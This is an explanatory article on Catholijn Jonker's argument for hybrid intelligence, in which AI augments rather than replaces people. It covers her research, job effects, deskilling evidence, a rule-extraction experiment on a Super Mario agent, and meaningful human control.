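# Catholijn Jonker's argument for AI that augments rather than replaces humans

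## Who is Catholijn Jonker, and what does she mean by hybrid intelligence?

Catholijn Jonker (born 1967) is a Dutch computer scientist and a professor of artificial intelligence at Delft University of Technology and Leiden University. She studies negotiation, trust and teamwork among computer programs and between programs and people. In talks, interviews and a podcast, she argues that AI should work as a partner that extends what people can do and leaves them in control. She and her colleagues call this hybrid intelligence.

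Jonker wrote her doctoral thesis (Utrecht, 1994) on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. She then spent ten years as a researcher at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and two as a professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen. She moved to Delft in 2006 and added a part-time chair at Leiden in 2017.

Much of her later work is about software agents, programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf and must interact with other programs and people. A personal research grant in 2007 paid for the Pocket Negotiator, a system that advises human negotiators. She also started the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which researchers enter programs that bargain with one another. In 2024 she received the Autonomous Agents Research Award. According to ACM SIGAI's *Catholijn Jonker (2024 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024),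 the selection committee singled out her models of the thinking involved in negotiation and teamwork.

That background shows in how she talks about AI. In a 2020 TU Delft interview, *Computer as a sheepdog*, she said her faculty was mainly interested in a dialogue in which person and machine each shed light on a shared problem. Each must therefore be able to explain its thinking to the other and learn from the exchange.

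### The definition

Jonker uses the definition from *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet et al., 2020), which defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people's intellect and capabilities instead of replacing them, and achieves goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. She is one of the paper's 26 authors, who are listed alphabetically, so the wording can't be credited to her in particular.

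The first half of the definition contrasts augmentation with replacement. Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task better while still taking part in it. Replacement means using AI to do a task without the person who used to do it. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist to judge augments the radiologist. If the hospital sends out the program's report without a radiologist looking at the image, the program has replaced the radiologist in that task, though perhaps not in the job.

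The second half of the definition sets a high bar for results. Researchers speak of human–AI synergy when a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Reaching a goal that was out of reach for both is more than that. Jonker's later wordings set a lower bar. In *Empowering Humans with Hybrid Intelligence*, on her website, she writes only of expanding human intellect instead of replacing it. In the abstract of a September 2025 keynote, *Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence to Strengthen the Reflective and Learning Capacity of Organisations*, Jonker (2025) claims that for knowledge-intensive work in changing contexts, the combination yields better solutions than people or AI could find by themselves. Experiments can test this claim of synergy, but they could not refute the first half of the definition, which states what its authors want AI to be for.

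The idea is much older than the paper. Its subtitle begins with "Augmenting Human Intellect", the title of a report that the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, later famous for the computer mouse, wrote for the US Air Force's research office. Engelbart (1962) set out a framework for using technology to help a person understand complicated situations and solve problems. In a shorter version the next year, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) explained that he meant raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the comprehension they need, and derive solutions. The gains he had in mind included both speed and better understanding.

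Akata and colleagues do not list Engelbart among their 22 references, so the case for a debt to him rests on the shared phrase and aim. Jonker also used the phrase in the title of her award lecture at AAMAS (2024), the conference on autonomous agents, "Augmenting Human Intellect in Negotiation". In the 2020 interview she suggested that the approach made her and her colleagues "quite unique in the world of artificial intelligence", though she acknowledged that other programmes had touched on the same vision. Engelbart's report qualifies that claim, but he wrote about technology as an instrument that directly aids an individual. Akata and colleagues want to promote machines "from tools to partners" that work in mixed teams with people, which requires abilities that an instrument does not need.

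### Four challenges

Akata and colleagues arrive at those abilities by comparing people with machines. In 2020 they judged that AI surpassed people at many tasks of pattern recognition, reasoning and optimisation, but lacked common sense and general knowledge of the world. The point about general knowledge is out of date, since today's language models have a great deal of it. They also judged AI poor at collaborating, adapting, acting responsibly and explaining itself, and these four weaknesses became the research programme.

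The *collaborative* challenge is to build AI that works in synergy with people. One requirement is a theory of mind, an idea of what someone else believes and wants. In a negotiation, it helps to know what the other side wants, and it can help further to know what they think you want. Akata and colleagues cite research in which software agents with this second kind of knowledge helped people reach better negotiated outcomes.

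*Adaptive* systems learn from people and adjust as circumstances change. The paper's example is a child with learning difficulties whose remedial teacher and therapist work with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot combines their expertise with its own observations of the child and suggests changes to the learning programme. Adaptation is difficult, and Jonker said in the 2020 interview that coaching systems of the time kept working for a few weeks at most. A system that keeps changing may also start to behave in unsafe or unacceptable ways, so Akata and colleagues want limits on what it may learn.

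AI is *responsible*, in the paper's sense, when it respects ethical, legal and social values and its designers have considered those values from the start. Jonker gave an example in 2020. She had chosen not to let the Pocket Negotiator advise its users to lie a little, although that advice might have served them well. A related idea is meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that somebody who understands the system can answer for what it does. The term appears in the mission statement on the slides of her keynote *Self-Reflective Hybrid Intelligence* (Jonker, 2022) and in the summary of her talk to technology managers, *Lecture at SIGNAL ’25* (Jonker, 2025).

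The *explainable* challenge is to find ways for people and AI to make their goals and strategies clear to each other. Explainable AI refers to methods that show people why a system gave a particular output. Akata and colleagues imagine a robot dog that keeps a teenage leukaemia patient company in hospital. It answers simple questions about diet or the day's schedule, passes medical questions to the right member of staff, and explains difficult terms, remembering what it has already explained. Akata and colleagues add that good explanations are selective and contrastive. People want to know why this happened rather than something else, and seldom want the whole chain of causes.

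They also report that explanations raise people's trust in a system and help them judge whether its decisions are accurate. But trust can rise without people getting better at judging accuracy. This may lead to overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong or when one's own judgment is better.

The classroom and hospital scenarios, and a third about a research assistant, are sketches of a possible future. Akata and colleagues had tested early versions of all three by 2020 and called the results preliminary.

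### Knowledge-based systems and neural networks

How far a machine can explain itself depends on how it is built. Jonker described the two main ways of building one, both dating from the 1960s or a little earlier, in a talk to the Dutch Senate on 5 October 2021. The Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst Kunstmatige intelligentie/AI* (2021) contains a verbatim transcript of the talk.

A knowledge-based system works from facts and rules that people have written down and can read and edit. Akata and colleagues give the example of tax and benefit law. Specialists turn the legislation into rules, an official enters the facts of a case, and the program applies the rules to those facts. If the outcome looks wrong, somebody can find the rule that produced it. Jonker told the senators that people know what knowledge such a system contains because they put it there themselves. They can check it and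 steer it. Building and maintaining the system is laborious because experts find it hard to put their knowledge into words, interviewing them is slow and expensive, and somebody has to keep the rules up to date.

A neural network, loosely modelled on the brain, learns patterns from data. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength that training adjusts. When the network classifies an example correctly, Jonker explained, training strengthens the connections that produced the answer, and when it is wrong, training works backwards to correct them. In older forms of machine learning, people chose the features that mattered. To tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, they might have the program measure how much of the digit was curved and how much was straight. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, which find their own features.

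Jonker illustrated the difference with a story from the late 1980s or early 1990s about two teams trying to get a computer to fly a small aeroplane. One team questioned pilots and other experts and wrote down what they knew. After three weeks of work by thirty people, the computer still could not fly the plane. The other team connected the controls to a computer, let a pilot fly, and within a day had a system that could fly the plane. Jonker named neither the teams nor a source, so the figures are best treated as illustrative.

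The second team gained speed but lost insight. The knowledge in a neural network is spread over all its connections, and Jonker told the senators that nobody can point to one unit and say that it holds the reason for a decision. This spread also helps a network, like a brain, cope with a little damage. She called deep-learning systems, "roughly speaking", not explainable, which was too strong even in 2021. Akata and colleagues had already described methods that recover part of what a network has learned. One method tests whether a simple model can predict the grammar of a sentence from the activity in a single layer. Such methods give only partial answers, and reading a rule is still far easier.

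A more recent form of written-down knowledge is the knowledge graph, a store of explicit, linked statements. For example, a program can combine "Jonker works at Delft" and "Delft is in the Netherlands" to conclude that Jonker works in the Netherlands. If the conclusion is false, a person can look up where each statement came from and correct any error.

Jonker wants to place a readable system on top of unreadable neural networks, which she compared in the Senate to putting a window in a black box. She does not propose returning to rules alone, because neural networks perform better on many tasks.

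### The Hybrid Intelligence Centre

In August 2019 the project won €19.0 million from the Gravitation programme, funded by the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science and administered by the Dutch Research Council. According to the University of Groningen (2019), the project was one of six winners in a round worth more than €100 million. Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at VU Amsterdam, was the main applicant, and Jonker was one of five co-applicants.

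The six universities behind the project are VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* dates the ten-year programme from 2020 to 2029. Some later accounts list seven universities because Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*. Van Harmelen leads the Centre, and Jonker's 2025 speaker biography calls her its coordinator. About halfway through the programme, van Harmelen reported in *Hybrid Intelligence* that it had 50 academic staff and a first intake of 30 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, with 20 more in the second.

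Van Harmelen described some of their work in VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, an article from around the same time. Most diabetes apps try only to change the patient's behaviour. The Centre's researchers are developing one that also involves the family doctor, nurses and pharmacist, and that could explain their advice more clearly to the patient. Another group is working with microsurgeons in Rotterdam who want to direct their camera with spoken medical language. Both projects keep the professional in the task, as the definition requires. Van Harmelen gave no figures on whether patients or surgeons do better.

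### Where Jonker has made her case

Jonker has argued for hybrid intelligence in public since the grant. In Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019), she compared the machine to a dog that strengthens a shepherd's ability to herd sheep. The Delft interview took its title from this image a year later. Since 2025, she and van Harmelen have co-hosted the podcast Hybrid Society, which Joshiya Mitsunaga presents. Her website lists her recent talks.

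| Date | Occasion | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Comment on the grant | Symbiosis of human and artificial intelligence | Short quotation |
| 2020 | Interview with TU Delft | Partnership, ethics, jobs | Full text |
| 5 October 2021 | Talk to the Dutch Senate | Kinds of AI and how to open the black box | Verbatim record |
| 2022 | Keynote at IC3K, a conference on knowledge engineering | Human values, monitoring AI with logic | Slides |
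| 2024 | Award lecture at AAMAS | AI in negotiation | Abstract |
| September 2024 | Keynote at IntelliSys | From artificial to hybrid intelligence | Short summary |
| October 2024 | Keynote at World Summit AI, Amsterdam | Negotiation, fairer decisions | Short summary |
| May 2025 | Lecture at SIGNAL ’25 | Software development, generative AI | Summary of main points |
| September 2025 | Keynote at FedCSIS, a computer science conference | Organisations that learn | Abstract |
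| 2025 to March 2026 | Podcast *Hybrid Society* | Values, trust, democracy, negotiation | Recordings |

Jonker's two fullest written statements, the interview and the Senate talk, date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so what she said then about the limits of AI referred to much weaker systems. The Senate talk was a briefing rather than evidence on a particular bill. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology assessment institute that helped prepare the meeting, wrote that the meeting was meant to acquaint all senators with the nature and impact of AI.

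The podcast is the main source for Jonker's views on the current generation of AI. She takes part in five of the seven episodes published by March 2026. In October 2025 she discussed overreliance with the researcher Siddharth Mehrotra, and in January 2026 she discussed the use of AI to process citizens' opinions. Her latest known public statement is in the episode of 20 March 2026, where she and Selene Báez Santamaría of VU Amsterdam discuss AI systems that learn through dialogue and can recognise what they do not know.

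## Why does she want AI to be a partner and not a replacement?

Jonker argues that people and machines have different kinds of intelligence. Each is good at some things the other does badly, so they should achieve more together than either could alone. She therefore wants researchers to work on combining them. In the 2020 interview with TU Delft, she said she saw "much more potential" in systems that collaborate with people, adapt to changing circumstances and explain their actions.

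She still held the first claim in March 2026, in Hybrid Society's *What if AI has a True Purpose?*, the podcast episode with Selene Báez Santamaría. Báez Santamaría's program uses a knowledge graph to store what people say in conversation, who said it and how sure they sounded. It asks questions to fill gaps and clear up contradictions. Jonker expected people to find it less smart than ChatGPT, but she valued its transparency and called it a "different type of intelligence", which is what she looks for in hybrid intelligence.

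The claim that AI and humans have fundamentally different abilities fits large language models less easily, because these models learn from human writing and converse fluently. Jonker thinks the fluency misleads people into treating the models as they treat one another. For example, people thank them, which they would not do with a pocket calculator. Korteling and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, also argued that AI has fundamentally different abilities from biological minds, though they added "for the time being". They left open whether researchers should build partners with human-level intelligence or systems that only make up for human limitations.

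Two workers are useful to each other only if each has something the other lacks and the gain outweighs the trouble of working together. What machines lack has changed since 2020, when Jonker imagined a research assistant that would search the literature, check whether anyone had already tested a hypothesis, discuss strategy and eventually earn a place as co-author, which she thought was "still quite some way off". AI systems now do most of these things. So anyone who bases the case for partnership on complementary strengths has to ask again, with each generation of AI, what the person contributes.

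Jonker also cares about people's autonomy. Her Senate slides, *Een blik op de toekomst van verantwoorde AI* ("A look at the future of responsible AI"), contrast two futures. In one, AI strengthens people's autonomy, enriches their experiences, opens up new activities and strengthens democracy. In the other, it reduces autonomy, replaces experiences, makes people redundant and threatens democracy. In March 2026 she said that people have to make their own decisions about their own lives, a principle that can justify leaving a decision to a person even when a machine would make a better one.

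The TU Delft interviewer, rather than Jonker herself, wrote that mainstream AI had always aimed at autonomous systems that can replace people. Jonker's colleague Frank van Harmelen illustrates this "classical automation perspective" in his slides with forecasts by Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. Musk guessed in 2015 that cars would be fully self-driving in about three years. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. But driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the missed deadlines are weak evidence that AI will never replace people.

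"Always" is too strong, as Engelbart's work in the 1960s shows. Still, in *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson also saw a tilt towards automation. He attributed it to technologists, executives and policymakers all having stronger incentives to imitate human labour than to extend it. He worried chiefly that workers replaced by machines lose the power to bargain for a share of the gains, which augmented workers keep because they are still needed.

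### The sheepdog, the horse and the robot

Jonker mostly explains partnership with animal comparisons. In a 2020 comparison to a sheepdog, the dog can outrun the flock, and the shepherd knows which field the flock has to reach. The dog is skilled and acts partly on its own judgment, but the shepherd sets the purpose.

She gave the Senate three more examples in October 2021, recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van drie deskundigenbijeenkomsten* (2021). She said she had picked them to stress that an AI system can be autonomous and have its own intelligence. She asked how such a system could work well with a person.

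Jonker's first comparison was a horse and rider. A horse is stronger and faster than its rider and has a will of its own. The rider steers it with thin reins and the knees. A horse trained by force performs worse than one whose rider has built a partnership with it. She added that a horse jumps higher with a rider than without one, because people see depth better and can judge the distance and height of the fence. This is a claim of synergy, and the only one among her comparisons that someone could check by measuring jumps. She cited no measurements, and a rider also adds weight that the horse must lift.

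Her second example was a dog that senses an epileptic seizure coming and warns a child to sit down. The child cannot feel the seizure approaching, so the dog makes it safe to play outdoors or walk to school. The child also cannot check the warning and has to trust the dog, but sitting down unnecessarily does little harm. A doctor or benefits official is in the same position when an AI system warns them of something they cannot see for themselves, but more is at stake.

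The last example was a Nao robot that keeps children company in hospital while they learn to live with diabetes. It plays games with them and teaches them about the illness. The robot walks badly and has trouble working out where it is, so the children look after it by moving it to the right spot and keeping it from falling over. Jonker said that the child and the robot each have something to offer the other, and that a bond grows from this. But the children's help depends on the robot's clumsiness, which engineers are trying to fix. She also said the robot was useful because hospital staff do not always have time. If staff would otherwise have played those games, the robot replaces a little of their work as well as augmenting the child's learning.

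The animal comparisons help explain how a person can direct a partner that is stronger or has sharper senses, but they are little help when the partner understands the task better than the person in charge. The rider chooses the course and the shepherd chooses the field, and neither the horse nor the dog will ever learn to choose better. Dogs and horses have also had much the same abilities for thousands of years, which gave people time to learn how to handle them. AI systems improve within months, and some now plan tasks as well as carry them out.

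### AI as an amplifier

In March 2026 Jonker described AI as an amplifier. She imagined a group using Báez Santamaría's program while working on a complex problem. If they all want a solution, a reliable record of everyone's views helps them understand the situation before they decide. But one of them can use the same record, if the group is close to a fight, to prove that another said something different yesterday and so can't be trusted.

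The amplifier comparison is more guarded than the animal ones because an amplifier can make matters worse even when it works perfectly, whereas a good sheepdog makes herding easier for any competent shepherd. Jonker concluded that people should not use such a system without understanding what it might do to them. The effect also depends on the designer, who can make the program look for a wide range of opinions or for confirmation of one. Asked about systems that counsel people or support them mentally, she said they should be a tool and not a replacement for human caregivers.

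In the same conversation, Báez Santamaría distinguished between AI as a tool and AI as a partner, two descriptions that seem to conflict. A tool is enough when the task is well defined. When people do not know what help they need, or the task keeps changing, they need an agent that can make small decisions, such as which question to ask next. In Jonker's view, people keep the important decisions in both cases.

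### Jobs

In 2020, Jonker was fairly calm about employment. For humanity as a whole she saw "nothing new under the sun", except perhaps the pace. Some jobs would disappear and others would replace them, as had always happened. But she expected painful consequences for many individuals and called for vigilance. She also thought AI might help people who lost their jobs find out what else they could do.

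Economic history gives her partial support. David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also found that inventions that augmented an occupation tended to raise demand for its workers, while inventions that automated its tasks lowered it. But new work does not always keep pace with automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguished between automation, which moves tasks from workers to machines, and the creation of new tasks in which workers have the advantage. In the United States, automation sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed down in the three decades to 2017, compared with the four decades before.

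Evidence on how recent AI affects workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after accounting for how each firm was doing. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and much less where they use it to augment their work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Both studies cover the chatbots of 2025 and earlier, which could do far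 less unsupervised than today's agents.

Dutch reports are consistent with the American payroll data. Frank Verduijn, a labour market adviser at the benefits agency UWV, told the broadcaster EO that starter jobs are becoming scarcer, partly because of AI. He gave the example of young staff at law firms who search statutes to prepare a case, a task ChatGPT can already do. He said that few whole jobs disappear, but that almost every occupation loses some tasks. The economist Anna Salomons similarly notes in *Jobs at risk*, an article in Radboud University's magazine Vox, that analysing images is only one part of a radiologist's job.

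It would be a mistake to conclude that jobs are safe as long as AI takes over tasks and a person stays involved. Suppose that ten caseworkers at a benefits office handle 20 files a day each, or 200 in all. The office buys a tool that drafts the assessments. Each caseworker now handles 40 files a day, and still reads and decides every one of them. This is augmentation by any reasonable standard. The number of caseworkers the office needs is the number of files divided by the number each can handle:

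- If there are still 200 files a day, the office needs 200 / 40 = 5 caseworkers.
- If the number of files doubles to 400, it needs 400 / 40 = 10 caseworkers.

In general, employment holds up only if demand grows as fast as output per worker. If a firm passes its savings on to customers, the growth in demand depends on how strongly they respond to lower prices. Let *e* be the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the tool doubles output per worker and halves the price, a firm with ten workers will need 10 × 2^(*e* − 1) workers. That is about seven if *e* is 0.5, ten if *e* is 1, and about fourteen if *e* is 1.5. A benefits office is near the bottom of this range, because people do not apply for benefits more often when files become cheaper to process. A backlog would keep all ten busy for a while. The office could also keep them at 20 files a day and have them spend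 twice as long on each, so that applicants get better decisions and nobody loses a job. Hybrid intelligence is compatible with all these outcomes, and the employer chooses among them.

One of Jonker's own early projects raises the same issue. In *To me it's always about we* (2024), she told the ICT Research Platform Netherlands about a knowledge-based system her team built for factories that spin yarn, where only a handful of people could trace the cause of a production problem. The system explained its advice, so machine operators could solve problems without calling in an expert. It augmented the operators but replaced the expert's visits. This probably did the experts little harm, since there were so few of them, and Jonker did not mention any job losses. In the same interview, she said that the Pocket Negotiator, and AI in general, was meant to complement people, not replace them.

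Autor hopes for more cases like the yarn factory. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argued that AI could let people without elite training make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other costly experts. In a lecture in Rotterdam that August, he predicted that AI and an ageing population would narrow the gap between the highly educated elite and everyone else (De Telegraaf, 2024). On this view, augmentation redistributes work between groups of people. Operators gain partly because the expert's knowledge is no longer scarce, so a policy of augmenting workers still has to specify which workers.

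### Laziness and lost skill

Jonker raised another worry in 2020. She wondered whether people will become lazier if AI keeps making everything easier, and whether that laziness could eventually become part of our DNA. The genetic claim is speculation, because failing to practise a skill does not alter the genes a person passes on, and natural selection would need many generations. Some researchers have begun to test whether AI makes people lazier.

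The clearest warning that AI may erode people's skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop.

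The evidence is weaker for office work. Levels and Schokker (2026), writing in the Dutch economics journal *ESB*, warn that people switch off their critical thinking when AI seems reliable. They cite Michael Gerlich (2025), who surveyed 666 people and found that heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking. A survey cannot show which came first, since people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Levels and Schokker add that where context and judgment are essential, the outcome depends on how expert the user already is.

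The colonoscopy result is awkward for Jonker's position because AI augmented those doctors rather than replacing them. They held the instrument, watched the screen and made the decisions while AI also checked the images, yet their unaided skill apparently still declined. Beginners face a different problem because they have no skill to lose yet. A law firm that gives the statutes to ChatGPT instead of a junior saves wages but loses the work through which juniors learn to recognise a wrong answer. Jonker's partnership requires people who can correct the AI, so the firm will have to train them some other way.

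## How does she think people can stay in control?

Jonker presented her plan for control to the Dutch Senate in October 2021 under the title "human over AI over AI". She wants to place a readable knowledge-based system on top of the unreadable neural network. People, above both, would question the readable system and steer the network through it, much as the rider in her horse comparison steers with thin reins.

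### Which kinds of AI can people steer?

In her slides, Jonker ranks three kinds of AI by how well people can explain and steer them. Knowledge-based systems come first. Classical machine learning, in which people choose the features, comes second, and people can steer and check it to some extent. Deep learning comes last, and she describes it as hard to steer, hard to check and not explainable. Her point was that some forms of AI are more worrying than others.

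Her example of the middle category was SyRI, a Dutch government system that looked for benefit fraud by combining data such as fines, education, property and debts. The slide lists citizens among the people who could steer and check such a system a little, which overstates what they could do. In February 2020 a court in The Hague had ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The government had kept its risk model secret, and people can check even a readable system only if its owner gives them access.

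Jonker used a photograph of a husky to show the senators why a good success rate is not enough. A network trained to recognise wolves had labelled the dog a wolf, a mistake many people might also make, but the network had relied on the snow behind the animal. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2021), she also warned that a system which keeps learning from its own output can drift off course, like a sailing boat that the wind pushes sideways, so one inspection before launch would not catch the problem.

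### The Mario experiment

Jonker described an experiment with the video game Super Mario to show that a readable layer is possible. She had carried it out with three colleagues in Brussels. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) gives the details.

They first trained a neural network to play one level by trial and error. It gained points for red coins and lost points for green and blue ones. At each moment, the network received a code for the contents of each square in the 10-by-10 block around Mario. It then gave a probability to pressing each of five buttons and to doing nothing.

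Next they let the trained network play 50 rounds and recorded its actions. They counted an action as acceptable if its probability was at least 90% of the best action's. If the best action was jumping, with a probability of 0.50, the threshold was 0.45, so moving right at 0.46 was also acceptable. This tolerance keeps the rules short. In a simpler test, an agent had to reach the top right corner of a 20-by-20 grid, where going up and going right are usually equally good. A standard rule-learning program produced different rules for different parts of the grid. The tolerant version needed only two rules, which were to go right to the edge and then go up.

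The program then searched the Mario recordings for rules of the form "if these squares contain these things, do this". It scored each candidate as follows:

score = share of situations covered × (success rate where the rule applies − success rate of the same action overall)

Suppose a rule for jumping covers 200 of 1,000 situations. Jumping is acceptable in 180 of those 200, and in 600 of all 1,000. The rule's score is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06. A rule that covers only ten situations but is right every time scores 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.004, so the scoring favors broad rules over narrow ones that are always right.

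The result was a list of ten rules, which a reader works through in order. One rule sends Mario to the right when there is a brick in a particular square and a red coin in another. The last rule makes him jump if no other rule applies.

These rules did badly when Coppens and colleagues used them to play the game. Seven of the ten rules end in a jump. Jumping is most often the best move, but Mario also has to go right to finish the level. A summary can therefore match a network's choices most of the time and still leave out what makes the network succeed. An official who relied on such a summary of a fraud detection system could be badly misled about the few cases that matter most.

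The last step was to add exceptions. The network played again while the program recorded each time the rules would have led to a different choice. The program grouped these disagreements by the rule that produced them and learned narrower rules from them. One rule with two conditions gained an exception with seven conditions. Over 50 more rounds, the refined rules scored about as well as the network. The ten original rules remained as an outline, with the exceptions listed under them.

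Jonker told the senators that people and machine would look for these exceptions together. As she described it, the system recommends something and gives its reason when the person asks. If the person objects that this case is different and explains why, the system restates the explanation to check that it has understood, then generates new examples for the network to learn from. No person took part in the published experiment, because the program found the exceptions by itself. Jonker did say that AI could do this search too. But Coppens and colleagues only changed the rules to fit the network, and didn't try changing the network in response to a person's objection. Their experiment supports her claim that people can read a network's strategy, but doesn't test her claim that they can steer it.

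Mario is also an easy case because every square contains something with a name. The network in the husky example received the photograph as coloured dots, and nobody could learn from a rule about dots that snow was the problem. Coppens and colleagues acknowledge that when the inputs mean nothing to users, somebody has to link them to concepts they understand.

Jonker told the senators that, by her rough estimate, the readable layer would double either the time or the computing power needed to develop a system, though both layers would run efficiently once finished. When GroenLinks senator Kluit asked how the public sector could get enough expertise to inspect such systems, Jonker said that designers should plan for transparency from the first day and that experts should stay on in the teams that use the system. Pressed on how much money was needed, she said billions, from the Netherlands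 and its neighbours together. The chair asked when the window in the black box would be ready for use. She replied that it could be fairly soon for one specific system, but that a general solution would be hard.

Coppens and colleagues worked out the network's strategy from its behaviour alone. Other researchers have since made progress in understanding what happens inside networks. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most individual neurons are understandable, and estimated that about 90% of those in one open language model have one main function. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Jonker's statement on her 2021 slides that "you don't know what they know" is therefore out of date as a general claim. Her narrower point, that nobody can pick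 out one unit as the reason for a decision, holds up better, because many neurons contribute to each decision and knowing what each one does does not fully explain how they produced it together.

### Meaningful human control

Even if people can read a system, somebody still has to answer for what it does. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might kill and nobody would be responsible. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018:

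- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both how it works and what is morally at stake, and others can trace its behaviour back to that understanding.

Jonker and van den Hoven wrote *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) with eleven co-authors to help engineers apply these conditions. The paper compares tracking to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. It proposes four properties that a system under meaningful human control must have to some degree, but does not claim that the four together are enough.

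In the March 2026 podcast, Báez Santamaría suggested that her knowledge-graph agent could serve as a diary for people with dementia. It might ask someone whether the breakfast with a cousin they mentioned last time actually took place. People can also have their information completely removed from its memory, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

On Hybrid Society, Jonker said that nobody should give the agent to a patient as it is. It would need knowledge from experts on the condition, and it would have to be used alongside normal human care. She would not use it without a human moderator who knows when to step in and stop the conversation. She also compared the agent to a product that comes with a stated purpose and safety warnings, saying that you don't give a knife to a small child.

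Her stated purpose corresponds to the first property, an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers use the term operational design domain for the conditions, such as types of road, in which a self-driving system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the question of where it ought to work. The diary can ask about anything in its memory, but the designers, carers and family would have to settle beforehand whether it should ask a woman how her husband is if he has died and she has forgotten. They may disagree.

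The second property is that people and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. The knowledge graph helps because a carer can look up what the agent has stored and who said it. But the agent records what people say, whether or not it is true, and its main source is a patient with a failing memory. If the patient says she has had lunch, the graph correctly records that she said so, but a carer who takes this as proof that she has eaten has misunderstood the agent.

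The third property applies to Jonker's moderator. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they are able to use, and being able to use it includes having enough time. Suppose 40 residents of a care home each talk to the agent for half an hour a day. That makes 20 hours of conversation, and a moderator on an eight-hour shift could listen to at most 40% of it. For the rest, they would rely on software to flag conversations that seem to be going wrong, which is another case of Jonker's "human over AI over AI". The moderator would have to know how often the flagging fails.

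The last property is an explicit link between what the AI does and the decisions of people who knew they were responsible. The graph can trace a statement to the person who made it but cannot show who decided that the agent may bring up a dead husband, so the developers and the care home would have to record such decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that people can be fully in control of a system and still use it to do wrong.

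### When the overseer misses the error

Requiring a human overseer may even make people less safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green pointed out that many policies let governments use algorithms as long as a person has some control over the final decision. Nobody had thoroughly examined whether these policies work. He argued that if people can't oversee algorithms as intended, the policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without solving the problems that made scrutiny necessary.

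There are good reasons to doubt that people can stay in control. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the problem to the 1980s, when researchers found that people followed the advice of computer systems even when it was clearly wrong. Information about a system does not necessarily prevent this. In a 1994 study, it gave people a more accurate idea of how reliable an expert system was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. This is a problem for Jonker's readable layer, since people may understand the explanation and still follow bad advice.

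The overseer may also take the blame when a system goes wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as scapegoats in this way, and give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations. Vlek reports in *AI moet een mens helpen, niet vervangen* (2024) that Rineke Verbrugge, a logician in Groningen and co-founder of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, thinks a person should make the final decision in matters of life and death. The final say is not enough to satisfy the third property, since a doctor with two minutes for each scan has the authority to overrule the AI but little ability to do so.

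Jonker and Siddharth Mehrotra, a researcher at Delft, offer a partial answer in their work on appropriate trust, where people's idea of how well a system performs matches its actual performance. Too little trust also does harm, and Mehrotra and colleagues mention accidents in which operators ignored correct information from their control systems. An overseer with appropriate trust could concentrate on the cases where the system is weak instead of being equally suspicious of everything.

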